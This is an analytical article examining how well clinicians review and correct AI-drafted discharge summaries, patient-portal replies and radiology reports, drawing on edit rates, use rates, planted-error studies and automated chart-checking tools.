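Small and colleagues studied 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. They compared two versions of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. The patient's own doctors wrote one version, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drafted the other in stages. The models summarised each note, merged the results into daily summaries, described what had changed from one day to the next, and wrote the narrative from those descriptions.

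Ten residents spent 10 minutes with each patient's chart, without the discharge narrative, and then had three minutes to improve each version of the narrative. They didn't know whether a doctor or a machine had written it. They aimed to make each version complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation-free, a standard called the 4Cs.

| Average per summary | Machine-written | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
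| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Edit distance in characters | 617 | 782 |
| Edit rate | 31.5% | 44.8% |

Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who had written the originals. Two of them rated each pair, for 200 ratings in total. They found the edited machine versions more complete than the physician versions, and about as concise and cohesive.

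The physician version was better on confabulation in 26% of ratings and the machine version in 9.5%, with no difference in the rest. In 43 of the 52 ratings that favoured the physician version, it was only slightly better. The attendings attributed many of the machine's confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues say that working from summaries of summaries often scrambled the order of events, and that newer models don't need this workaround.

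### Less editing and better drafts

Small and colleagues conclude from the lower edit rate that the machine drafts were better than the physicians' summaries. The completeness ratings offer some support, but the comparison gave the machine an advantage. The researchers had spent six weeks refining its prompt to fit the 4Cs standard, whereas the patients' doctors had written their summaries for everyday use. Residents editing to that standard would therefore find less to change in the machine drafts.

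The time limit may also have widened the gap in edit rates. The difference in edit distance, 617 characters versus 782, could be due to chance. If the residents edited until their three minutes ran out, the longer machine drafts would have lower edit rates because the formula divides by length.

The physicians' summaries also varied much more in length, so some were probably very short. A resident who expanded one of these would have produced a high edit rate even if the original was entirely accurate.

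The versions that residents edited less were rated as containing more confabulation after editing. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the study can't be used to calculate a correction rate or to distinguish retained errors from introduced ones.

Most of the gap is more likely to come from retained errors than from errors the residents added, because they typed less new text into the machine drafts and so had fewer chances to introduce errors. Machine drafts may also start with more errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared machine-written and physician-written summaries for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. The machine-written narratives averaged 2.9 errors each, and the physicians' averaged 1.8.

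Small and colleagues describe their result as the first evidence that machine drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. Automation bias could be part of the reason. But if the machine drafts started with more errors, more would remain even with equally careful checking by the residents. The researchers acknowledge that their time limits may have been too tight and let more errors through than usual.

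### Stanford's pilot

From August to October 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed Stanford unit received machine-drafted summaries by email every morning and could use or ignore them. François Grolleau and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. The physicians used the machine's text for 219 of 384 discharges (57%). The main outcomes were harm, use, errors, time and physician wellbeing, and did not include how much of the text the physicians changed.

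The physicians gave feedback on 100 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm even unedited, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm, which leaves 11 with some potential for mild harm. (Stanford's article gives 21, but the total would then be 110.)

The draft with the moderate rating recorded that a patient had stopped intravenous antibiotics and started oral ones. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Another doctor could have mistaken the oral antibiotics for a continuation of the treatment. Independent reviewers later concluded that the summary posed no risk.

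The feedback covers 88 of the 219 drafts that physicians used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't, so rejected drafts are underrepresented.

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers as saying that physicians could identify the omissions during review. The physicians themselves reported the omissions that were counted, so they had necessarily identified those. These omissions included plans for stable chronic conditions and doubt about the diagnosis.

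Physicians also overestimated how much time they saved. Nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary, but the median time had been only 10.7 minutes before the pilot. It fell to 7.8 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers think revising a draft feels like less work than writing one. Or physicians may have spent less time reading the chart, which wouldn't show up in a log of time spent in the discharge summary. If so, part of the saving came from cutting back on reading they would need to do to check the draft properly.

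### Supervising Google's g-AMIE

A doctor who supervises someone else's consultation also has to judge a note about a patient they haven't met. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of supervision with g-AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients by text but leaves diagnosis and advice to a doctor. After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps. The supervisor can edit both alongside the transcript, which is a complete record of the interview, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

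Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same patients under the same restrictions. The 20 supervising doctors didn't know who or what had conducted each interview.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of confabulated or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
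| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

Vedadi and colleagues report that supervisors were consistently able to correct the confabulations. This is encouraging, but it comes from a qualitative review, not a measured correction rate.

Independent doctors rated the notes before and after editing and found no significant improvement in the quality of care, including whether the diagnoses and plans were appropriate. The supervisors' edits improved the diagnosis in four of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13.

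Both findings can be true, because many of the edits were unrelated to confabulation. Supervisors often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons given for preferring one diagnosis to another. A rater might mark down the shorter note even if everything left in it was correct. Vedadi and colleagues add that supervisors and raters may have had different readers in mind, such as the patient, the next doctor or the insurer.

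Most of the confabulations were also too subtle for the researchers to tell whether they would affect care. In one note where the error might have affected care, g-AMIE missed the patient's upper right abdominal pain and then wrote that gallbladder inflammation was less likely. Correcting a few errors like this would barely change an average across 60 scenarios. Raters also gave g-AMIE's unedited notes very few poor scores for accuracy, which left little room for improvement.

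The study therefore shows that supervisors can edit a lot without making a note measurably better, though it doesn't show that supervision is useless. Across all three groups, supervisors believed that 40% of the sections they reviewed needed changes that were probably clinically significant. But the raters approved of the supervisor's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and often objected that the supervisor hadn't edited the notes appropriately. Review also took about 60% as long as an entire consultation by text had taken doctors in an earlier study.

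### Links to the source notes

A g-AMIE supervisor can read the whole transcript beside the note, but a hospital chart is usually too long to read in full. After its study, NYU Langone began linking every fact in a draft to the clinical note it came from, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. William Small, the study's lead author, told the magazine that clinicians need to know that AI can convince them its output is correct.

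*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how MedAgentBrief, the system in the Stanford pilot, creates its links as it drafts. A language model drafts a summary from the admission note and the last progress note. It then works through the other notes in date order, adding important information and tagging each new statement with its source. In a final pass, it looks for unsupported claims to remove or correct, and the software turns the tags into links.

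Links make it much quicker to check a single detail. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that changed the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from "moderate" to "severe". A doctor who opened the source note could spot the mistake in seconds. Links would have been less useful for the Stanford antibiotics summary. Its problem was a missing explanation, and the notes would presumably have confirmed that the intravenous drugs stopped and the oral ones started.

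*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* recounts a similar complaint from an online forum. A rehabilitation clinician received a well-written AI discharge summary from another hospital. It listed the patient's drugs but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant, or mention whether the patient had had a seizure. The summary could have had a correct link for every drug and still lacked this information.

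Clinicians also have to open the links. In a survey by Stoiacovici and colleagues, clinicians reported checking an average of 70% of AI-drafted content, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less.

No published study seems to have tested whether source links raise the correction rate for hospital summaries, and the evidence from related tasks is mixed. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a pilot in which physicians often reviewed charts faster with linked summaries and were no less accurate, but they were using the summaries to find information, not correcting them. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers worked with AI-written answers to questions about academic papers. They trusted the answers less when the software matched each claim to evidence than when it gave ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the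 same way. Time pressure, slow software and a complicated interface discouraged them from using the evidence.

Links could even make review worse. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a study in which physicians saw correct and incorrect AI recommendations on written cases. Some recommendations came with citations that supported the advice, while others had citations that only matched the topic or contradicted the advice. The paper concludes that a citation can replace a physician's scrutiny instead of prompting it. A doctor reviewing a summary might likewise take a link as a sign that someone has already checked the statement.

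### Automatic checks against the chart

Software can also do some of the checking. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits a summary into separate statements and retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the patient's chart for each one. A language model then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the chart. In one example, a summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. VeriFact flagged the statement because the nursing notes showed that the patient was intubated for a procedure. A reviewer could easily miss this error, since septic shock is a believable reason for intubation.

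To test the system, clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, and three clinicians judged each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that pace, one clinician would need 73 minutes to check the 30 statements in the intubation summary. A resident at NYU Langone had 13 minutes to read the chart and edit one version. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the VeriFact clinicians worked from PDF copies of the notes. Checking might be faster in a hospital's own record system, but it would still take much longer than most doctors can spend on a summary.

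VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on up to 92.7% of sentences in machine-written summaries. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives 93.2% for the published version. High agreement is easy to reach because the chart supports most of what these summaries contain. If it supported 90% of the statements, a checker that approved everything would score 90%.

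Reviewers mainly need the software to spot unsupported statements, but clinicians themselves often disagree about which statements are unsupported. Where at least one of the three clinicians judged a machine-written sentence or claim unsupported, agreement was only 31% to 34%. This group excludes every statement that all three accepted, so agreement was bound to be low, but it was barely better than chance even after a statistical adjustment.

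VeriFact also treats the chart as true, so it will pass an error copied from an old note. It may work less well after a doctor has edited the draft, because doctors add things that aren't in the chart yet. Chung and colleagues estimate that agreement on individual claims could fall from 88.8% towards 79.2%. VeriFact is therefore probably better suited to checking drafts than signed versions.

It can't detect omissions either, because it checks only the statements that are there. Grolleau and colleagues checked for omissions separately. For 30 patients, senior physicians chose three essential facts each from the original human-written summary, and ten language models voted on whether each fact appeared in the machine draft. For one set of drafts, the models' results matched those of a panel of seven physicians more closely than a single physician's typically did.

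MedAgentBrief's drafts included 65% of the essential facts when it used GPT-4o, now an old model, compared with 48% when GPT-4o wrote the summary in one step. Newer models did better. The researchers proposed having doctors name a few essential facts for each patient so that the software could immediately check the draft for them, but a doctor who first met the patient that morning might not know which facts to name.

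## Replies to patient messages

Most US health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some record systems now draft the replies. The number of messages rose by 157% during the Covid-19 pandemic and has stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

A reply mostly tells the patient what to do next, whereas visit notes and hospital summaries describe what has already happened. A doctor can quickly check the draft against the patient's message, which is usually short, and look up facts in the chart. This should catch a wrong name or a drug the patient no longer takes, but it won't show whether the advice is good, because that depends on what the doctor thinks is wrong with the patient.

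### Starting from the draft or from a blank reply

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, drafts replies. One language model sorts each incoming message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model then drafts a reply from the message, instructions for that category and details from the chart, such as the patient's age, allergies and medication list. The doctor sees the draft with the message and clicks to start from it or from a blank reply. The software doesn't let the doctor send the draft straight away.

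A doctor decides whether to start from the AI draft, which affects the use rate, and then how much to change it, which affects the edit rate. A doctor who spots a dangerous mistake and starts a blank reply instead has reviewed the draft well, but this lowers the use rate and isn't counted in an edit rate that covers only used drafts.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and the rate rose from 12% to 20% as the system's prompts improved. (TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes this as a fifth of providers, but it is a share of drafts.)

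The system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages were never answered. The 19.4% is presumably the share of answered messages whose reply began as a draft, since otherwise nearly every reply would have begun as one. If so, only about 4% of all drafts became replies. In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, a study of 30 primary care physicians, the software generated 66,200 drafts and showed 21,073, of which 2,264 were used. That is 11% of the drafts shown and 3% of those generated.

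Use rates from other live pilots also vary widely. The table combines these results with figures that Hu and colleagues collected.

| Pilot | Use rate |
|---|---|
| Groningen, 100 clinicians in 14 specialties | 58% |
| Wisconsin, follow-up with nurses added | 35.8% |
| Primary care and gastroenterology, 162 clinicians | 20% |
| New York, 75 health professionals | 19.4% |
| Wisconsin, physicians only | 17.5% |
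| Primary and specialty care, 119 clinicians and assistants | 12% |
| *Poetic or Prosaic?*, 30 primary care physicians | 11% |

A low use rate may reflect the drafts' length or tone rather than their accuracy. In New York, clinicians preferred short, readable and informative drafts, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Physicians leaned towards neutral wording, while support staff were more receptive to a warmer tone.

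In New York, replies that began as AI drafts took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for replies written from scratch. Clinicians chose which drafts to use, so some of the gap may be because they used drafts for easier messages. They also spent time reading drafts they didn't use. The researchers estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message, TechTarget reports.

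### What doctors in Groningen kept

Groningen's 58% is much higher than the other use rates, but many of the doctors who started from a draft seem to have kept little of it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared the drafts with 919 replies that doctors sent between March and June 2024, using ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1, which both count shared single words. They treated a BLEU-1 score below 10% as a sign that the doctor had discarded almost all of the draft.

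| How the reply began | Replies | Median ROUGE-1 | Median BLEU-1 | Median words in draft | Median words in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 390 | 16% | 1% | 49 | 34 |
| Draft, less than 10% match | 302 | 58% | 1% | 50 | 37 |
| Draft, at least 10% match | 227 | 86% | 51% | 53 | 54 |

On this measure, doctors kept a meaningful part of the draft in only 227 of the 919 replies, or 25%. The researchers suggest that some of the doctors' other 302 clicks on the draft were accidental.

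The two scores are hard to reconcile, though. For texts of about these lengths, the share of words in common should be fairly similar whichever text is the denominator. In the middle row, doctors kept more than half of the words by one score and almost none by the other. If ROUGE-1 is more accurate, the 10% cut-off excluded many drafts that doctors had edited and used.

The 86% score covers only replies that the researchers selected because they resembled the draft, which partly explains why it is high. The paper interprets it as the share of the draft that doctors used in their final message. The paper also reports that doctors "adjusted" 18% of the words in these replies, but this figure measures only the difference in length between the two texts. A doctor who replaced every word without changing the length would score 0%. Replies started from a blank message score 46%, although nobody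 edited a draft to produce them.

A small difference between a draft and the doctor's reply can matter. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with a stomach virus asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft said to wait until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks. The doctor noticed that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, which the draft hadn't mentioned. The doctor's reply said to wait four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

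Use of the drafts also differed between specialties. Neurologists started from the draft for 95% of their replies and oncologists for 21%, although all specialties had the same prompts. To comply with European rules on medical devices, the hospital had told the model not to give medical advice, so its drafts may have been less useful for clinical questions.

Total response time was almost the same for the 227 replies that kept part of the draft (153 seconds) and those started from a blank message (157 seconds). When doctors kept part of the draft, they spent less time writing but more time reading. The paper's abstract says the results suggest the drafts can be used safely, but the researchers didn't check the drafts or the sent replies for errors.

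### Estimating edits from real replies

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much clinicians would edit AI drafts by comparing each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. No clinicians edited the drafts. The Dartmouth researchers started with about 146,000 patient messages and the replies that clinicians had sent. They trained models on most of these and tested them on sets of 100 to 300 messages, for which they had either the original replies or new ones written by paid clinicians.

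A language model takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. Anything missing from the draft counts as an expected addition, and anything left over in the draft counts as an expected deletion. The score, called edit-F1, combines two shares:

recall = matching content ÷ all content in the clinician's reply

precision = matching content ÷ all content in the draft

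edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The two best models had edit-F1 scores of 25% and 26%, which the researchers interpret as a 25–26% reduction in clinicians' edits. That interpretation holds only if the alternative is deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply. Suppose a clinician's reply would have ten statements, the draft has 20, and four match. Recall is 40%, precision is 20% and edit-F1 is 27%, close to the averages for the best commercial model. Turning the draft into the reply takes 16 deletions and six additions, or 22 changes. That is 27% fewer than the 30 changes needed to delete the whole draft and write ten statements. But a clinician who starts with a blank reply only has to write the ten. Compared with that, using the draft saves writing four statements but requires reading 20 and deleting 16.

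Three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, and when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the average score was only 24%. The score is low because clinicians answer the same message in different ways, and every difference counts as editing work, even when the draft has no errors.

The Dartmouth method probably overestimates how much clinicians would change, including changes they ought to make, because a clinician who starts from a draft will probably accept some advice they wouldn't have written themselves. Scoring a machine translation against an independent human one has the same problem. In an experiment in *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), which also had doctors write from scratch, nine eye surgeons edited only 34 of 144 drafts. One left in advice to wait a week before washing the hair after surgery, though they would have said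 two weeks.

In one comparison, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions did so in only 2% of drafts. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, and clinicians did so in 34% of replies. For treatment plans, the figures were 82% and 19%. A doctor could easily overlook a missing question, because the draft already seems to answer the patient.

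Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested that adjusting to the drug might require some changes in diet, whereas a physician asked if she might be pregnant. Dartmouth describes the physician as replacing the AI's text, but Seegmiller and colleagues say their hospital network didn't allow their models on live messages, so the physician's question was presumably part of a separately written reply.

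The study didn't measure time either, so it can't show when editing a draft takes longer than writing a reply from scratch. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts would have a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of the content. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) relied on clinicians' impressions instead. They expected drafts from a hospital's own systems to need less editing than those from Epic, which sells medical record software, but they rated the expected effort for only 51 messages.

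### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested directly whether doctors catch mistakes in drafted replies, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI drafts, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four:

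- One draft had a typo in the name of a medication. A doctor could notice this without looking anything up, if they read the name carefully.
- Another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. The text would have read normally, so the doctor had to know the current guidance.
- A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. To catch this, the doctor had to realise from the patient's message that the situation was urgent.
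- The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. This is a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so general advice about stomach viruses could seem reasonable to a doctor who hadn't first worked out a diagnosis.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Only one physician dealt adequately with all four. One error was a typo, which was visible on the page but wasn't noticeably easier to catch than the others.

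For each flawed draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent it without edits, while 13 to 15 missed the error. So between four and eight physicians edited each flawed draft but left the error in. They would have passed an audit that used any edit as evidence of careful review.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians nevertheless said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. A favourable view of the set as a whole was understandable, since most of the 18 drafts had no planted error. The researchers suggest that this reliability may have made the physicians less vigilant.

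With only 20 physicians, these percentages are imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 40% to 85%. Four errors are too few to show which kinds physicians tend to miss. Because every physician worked from drafts, the study can't show how many would have overlooked the child's ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

The physicians may have been less careful because the setting was simulated and no real patient was waiting, or more careful because they knew researchers would look at their answers. They also had to work from the AI draft each time, whereas a doctor using a live system can ignore a poor one. Unedited replies may be rarer in practice, since *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live pilots almost always needed to edit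 drafts before sending them. Still, most physicians in the simulation missed two potential emergencies, which is a good reason not to rely on review alone.

### Errors in used and discarded drafts

If doctors mostly discard bad drafts, patients face less risk than the errors in the average draft suggest. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 1,570 messages from Stanford's health system. Physicians and a language model drew up a list of 59 kinds of error. A model then searched each draft for these errors, using up to five similar past messages and clinicians' replies to them as context.

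Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts (8.4%) and discarded 1,438. The model found 0.27 errors per draft in the used drafts (36 in total) and 0.69 per draft in the discarded ones (989 in total). Some kinds of error were less common in the used drafts, and others were slightly more common.

| Kind of error | Used drafts compared with discarded drafts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Incomplete answer to the patient's question | −8.0 |
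| Lack of empathy | −4.0 |
| Another patient's data or other wrong chart information | −2.4 |
| Wrong patient name in the greeting | −2.3 |
| Failure to escalate care | +1.1 |
| Incorrect guideline or standard of care | +0.9 |
| No advice on when to seek further help | +0.4 |
| Missing alternative diagnoses | +0.3 |

Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern. A doctor will quickly reject a draft that greets the wrong person, but may use a polite, seemingly complete answer that fails to tell the patient to go to hospital when it should. The evidence that subtle errors increased is weak, however, because 1.1 percentage points among 132 drafts is fewer than two drafts. A safer conclusion is that clinicians avoided many drafts with obvious errors but showed no sign of avoiding those with subtle clinical errors.

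The model's error coding was also unreliable. A physician who reviewed 100 of the messages found errors in 57 drafts, while the model found errors in 36. Their lists of errors matched exactly for only half the messages. The model found 58% of the individual errors the physician did, and only 44% of the errors it flagged were also marked by the physician. It was particularly weak at spotting breaches of local procedures, which are often undocumented. The overall gap between used and discarded drafts is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference, but the results for individual kinds of error are much less certain.

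These counts are for the drafts before editing. Chen and colleagues also had the sent replies, but they don't report how many of the 36 errors the clinicians removed.

### Edit rates for used drafts only

Leaving out discarded drafts makes a system look better, and in Groningen the effect could be large. Judging by ROUGE-1, doctors there kept about 86% of the draft in 227 replies. If they kept nothing in the other 692, the overall retention rate would be only about 21%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since ROUGE-1 scores suggest that doctors also kept some text in the 302 replies below the cut-off. *Poetic or Prosaic?* likewise reports strong similarity between drafts and sent replies, but only for the 3% of generated drafts that clinicians used.

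Selection can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose clinicians use 12 of every 100 drafts and change 10% of the text in each. After an upgrade, they change only 5% of the text in those 12, and eight more drafts become good enough to use with 40% of their text changed. The use rate rises from 12% to 20%, as it did in New York, but the average edit rate nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. Conversely, if clinicians lost patience and used only the best drafts, the edit rate would fall without any improvement in the software.

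The share of used drafts sent almost unedited depends on the same choice of denominator. Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the Wisconsin pilot, described in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*. Hu and colleagues report that clinicians used only 2.6% of the pilot's drafts with few or no edits. If that means 2.6% of all drafts, and clinicians used 17.5% of all drafts, about 15% of the used drafts went out almost unchanged. If it means 2.6% of used drafts, clinicians substantially rewrote nearly every draft they used.

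## Radiology reports drafted by image models

Dictation software types what a radiologist says about a scan. Newer models take the scan as input and write the findings, which the radiologist accepts or edits. Unlike most doctors checking a visit note, the radiologist has the source record (the scan) on screen and can usually open older scans and the patient's chart.

Checking a draft isn't easy even with the scan available, because the radiologist has to interpret the image to know whether the draft is right, and radiologists often interpret the same image differently. Someone who reads only the draft may find a misspelling or a contradiction, but won't find a tumour that the model missed.

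### From image to draft

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the workflow at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. After an X-ray, the model receives the new image, an earlier one for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. The model typically writes a report in three seconds. The draft appears in a template in the usual reporting software, where the radiologist edits and signs it. Including the radiologist's name presumably helps the model imitate that person's style, which alone could lower the edit rate.

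HOPPR's Presto takes findings from the practice's chosen image models and puts them into each radiologist's own template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026).

### Faster reading and more similar reports

For a 2025 study in *Radiology*, Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues had five radiologists interpret 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from a model called AIRead. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that average reading time was 34.2 seconds without drafts and 19.8 seconds with them. It also notes that the study's corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer.

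The radiologists also found more abnormalities. Sensitivity, the share of actual abnormalities that the reports mention, rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for a widened mediastinal silhouette (an unusually broad shadow between the lungs). It also rose for lesions of the lungs' lining. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* gives the range across the five radiologists for both sensitivity and specificity, which is the share of cases without an abnormality whose reports don't mention one.

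| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, lowest to highest radiologist | 54.2% to 80.7% | 71.1% to 80.8% |
| Specificity, lowest to highest radiologist | 84.9% to 93.4% | 85.2% to 87.3% |

The drafts made the five radiologists' results more alike, as one would expect if they all relied on the same text. The radiologist who had missed the most gained at least about 17 percentage points in sensitivity, and the one with the fewest false alarms lost at least six points in specificity. The convergence helps the weaker readers, but it also means one mistake by the model could end up in everyone's reports.

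A radiologist who accepts nearly every AI draft might do fairly well with one model and badly with another. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, three thoracic radiologists rated reports on emergency department X-rays without knowing who or what had written them. They recorded the most serious kind of disagreement in 5.3% of ratings for AIRead's unedited drafts, 13.9% for radiologists' own reports, and 16.8% to 43.0% for four other models.

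### More drafts accepted unchanged

In September 2025, Hong and colleagues published a follow-up in which five radiologists worked with drafts for 756 chest X-rays. The share of drafts they accepted without revision rose from 54.6% to 60.2% over the experiment, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. Reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. The radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. Two other radiologists assessed the results, and median scores for agreement and quality stayed stable for normal X-rays but varied significantly for abnormal ones.

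One explanation for the rise is that the radiologists learned what the model does well and stopped rewording sentences that were already correct. They had probably been doing a lot of needless rewording, because radiologists don't fully accept each other's reports either. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI drafts and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. A draft can also be good enough without being what the signer would have written. In a 2026 study covered by ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), AI drafts were about as acceptable as radiologists' reports by the standard criterion, but more likely to need some revision.

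The other explanation is that the radiologists checked less because most drafts had turned out to be fine. The unedited share would rise either way, but the effect on patients could be very different. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and that at first the radiologists accept 546 drafts unchanged, including 20 of the flawed ones. Later they accept 602. The number of flawed drafts they accept would stay at 20 if the 56 extra drafts were all correct, but would rise to 76 if they were all flawed.

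Reading time can't show whether a radiologist checked a draft, because accepting it saves typing either way. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, which had only three radiologists, time savings rose with the share of suggestions accepted, up to 27%. The review that gives Hong's reading times also describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI made reading faster only when it found nothing abnormal, cutting the time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Spending less time on normal X-rays makes sense, but this group would also include any X-rays with findings the AI missed.

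Hong and colleagues say that the growing acceptance "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports", and they call for studies in real clinics. Independent radiologists could test this most directly by comparing the unchanged drafts with the X-rays and checking whether the share with errors rose over time. Researchers could also plant errors in drafts early and late in the experiment and compare the correction rates.

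Sorting the edits would also help. If the radiologists stopped making stylistic changes but kept correcting findings, that would favour justified trust as the explanation. *RADAR* (2026), a set of test cases for AI systems that review radiology reports, suggests how to sort them. It uses differences between preliminary and final CT reports, and a radiologist graded each proposed edit as critical, moderate or negligible. It excludes edits about changes since an earlier scan, because nobody can verify those from a single CT.

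### Live use at Northwestern

Huang and colleagues studied the Northwestern drafts in ordinary care between November 2023 and April 2024. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists reported before they started using drafts. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, though the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no clear change in speed.

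The Northwestern radiologists' median edit rate (word edits divided by draft length) was 31% for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays, but the time saved didn't clearly differ between the two. The middle half of chest reports had edit rates from 16% to 60%, so fewer than 25% of chest reports were unedited, a much lower share than in Hong's follow-up. Radiologists may edit more when a real patient is waiting for the result. The drafts in the follow-up also contained only findings, without conclusions or recommendations, so radiologists had less text to disagree with.

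In a separate part of the study, the researchers ran the model on 97,651 X-rays to see if it could flag unexpected cases of pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The model missed nine of the 33 cases in which a radiologist had alerted the patient's clinical team. The radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, but the model's reports said there was no significant pneumothorax. A reviewer would need to edit only one word to change "no pneumothorax" to "small pneumothorax".

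Colleagues then reviewed 800 of the signed reports, half of them written with drafts, without knowing which. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy, or in how often reports had omissions or extraneous content. This is fairly reassuring, although a small difference would have been hard to detect because the raters agreed unanimously on only 61.4% of reports. The radiologists who used drafts also changed a lot of the text, so the result may not hold for those who accept most drafts unchanged.

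The study also counted addenda, which radiologists add to signed reports to correct errors. Reports written without drafts had 16 and those written with them had 17, about 0.1% in each group. But an error only leads to an addendum if somebody notices it. Transcriptionists who proofread signed reports at the Mayo Clinic found material errors in 1.9%, more than ten times that rate. The software and types of scan were different, but the gap suggests that addenda reveal only a small fraction of retained errors.

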